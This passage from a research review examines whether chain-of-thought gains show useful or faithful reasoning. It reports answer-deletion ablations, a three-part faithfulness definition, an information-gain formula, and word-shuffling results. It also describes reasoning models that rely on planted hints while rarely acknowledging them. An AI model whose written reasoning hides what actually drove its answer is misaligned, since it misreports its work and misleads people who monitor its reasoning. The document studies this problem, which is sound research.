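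Their audit also tested how much reasoning helps a model by restating the answer. They had models of 1.5 billion parameters write chains of thought, removed the final boxed answer, and gave the text back to the same model. They then repeated the test after deleting every other mention of the correct answer, along with the last sentence. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Source of the reasoning | Final box removed | All mentions and last sentence removed |
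|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, GSM8K | 75.5 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, MATH-500 | 34.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 68.8 | 49.5 |

The deletion removed between a quarter and a half of the accuracy. Papamichalis and Ruane attribute this drop to copying, but they note that the deletion can also remove a genuine last step, while paraphrases of the answer may remain. The true effect of copying could therefore be smaller or larger than the drop.

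Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found almost the opposite: accuracy hardly changed when they removed sentences that declared the answer, such as "therefore the answer is C". Differences between the two tests could explain this. Wang and Wei used newer models and multiple-choice questions, and they deleted only explicit declarations. An evaluator that can see the options may be able to choose the right one from the rest of the argument, while a small model without options may fail to redo a missing calculation. Before treating a gain as evidence of useful reasoning, researchers should test the effect of removing stated answers with their own evaluator and task.

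### Why a gain is not evidence of faithful reasoning

Even a gain that survives these checks doesn't show that the text describes how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets out three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. It must be sufficient (it largely determines the answer), complete (the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known) and necessary (changing the reasoning changes the answer).

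A gain measured with a separate evaluator is mainly evidence that the rationale is sufficient. If the evaluator is the model itself, the gain also shows that the rationale affects the model's answer, which is relevant to necessity, but neither kind of gain establishes that the rationale is complete.

For example, a prompt might contain a false hint that the answer is C. Before any reasoning, the model gives C a probability of 0.10 without the hint and 0.90 with it. The model then writes an argument for C that doesn't mention the hint. A separate evaluator that hasn't seen the hint might raise its probability for C from 0.10 to 0.80 after reading the argument, a gain of 2.08 nats, even though the argument leaves out the main cause of the model's answer. For the model itself, which has seen the hint, the argument might raise the probability only from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of 0.05 nats.

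According to research reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mention the hints they rely on less than 20% of the time.

Jia and colleagues tested several possible measures of faithfulness on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. One of the measures compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning. If P is the prompt and C the chain of thought, it equals

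Σ p(a | P, C) [log p(a | P, C) − log p(a | P)], summed over the answers a

The gain is the expected rise in the log-probability of the model's own answer when the model has access to its reasoning. It was smaller for Qwen3-8B, the model that acknowledged the hints more often. This is a clear counterexample to using a larger gain as a sign of more faithful reasoning, though two models are too few to show that larger gains generally accompany less faithful reasoning.

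The reasoning can also affect the answer without the evaluator following the argument. Wang and Wei gave models fixed chains of thought and changed only the order of the text. These are the accuracies for one of their model configurations over 1,500 examples:

| Text added to the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| Original reasoning | 84.2 |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5 |
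| Three-word pieces in random order | 78.3 |
| Words in random order | 69.6 |

Shuffling the sentences in the chain of thought reduced the 34-point gain by less than a point, and more than half of the gain remained even when every word was out of place. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the content of the reasoning mattered. But most of the benefit came from its words and short phrases, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model followed the steps in order.
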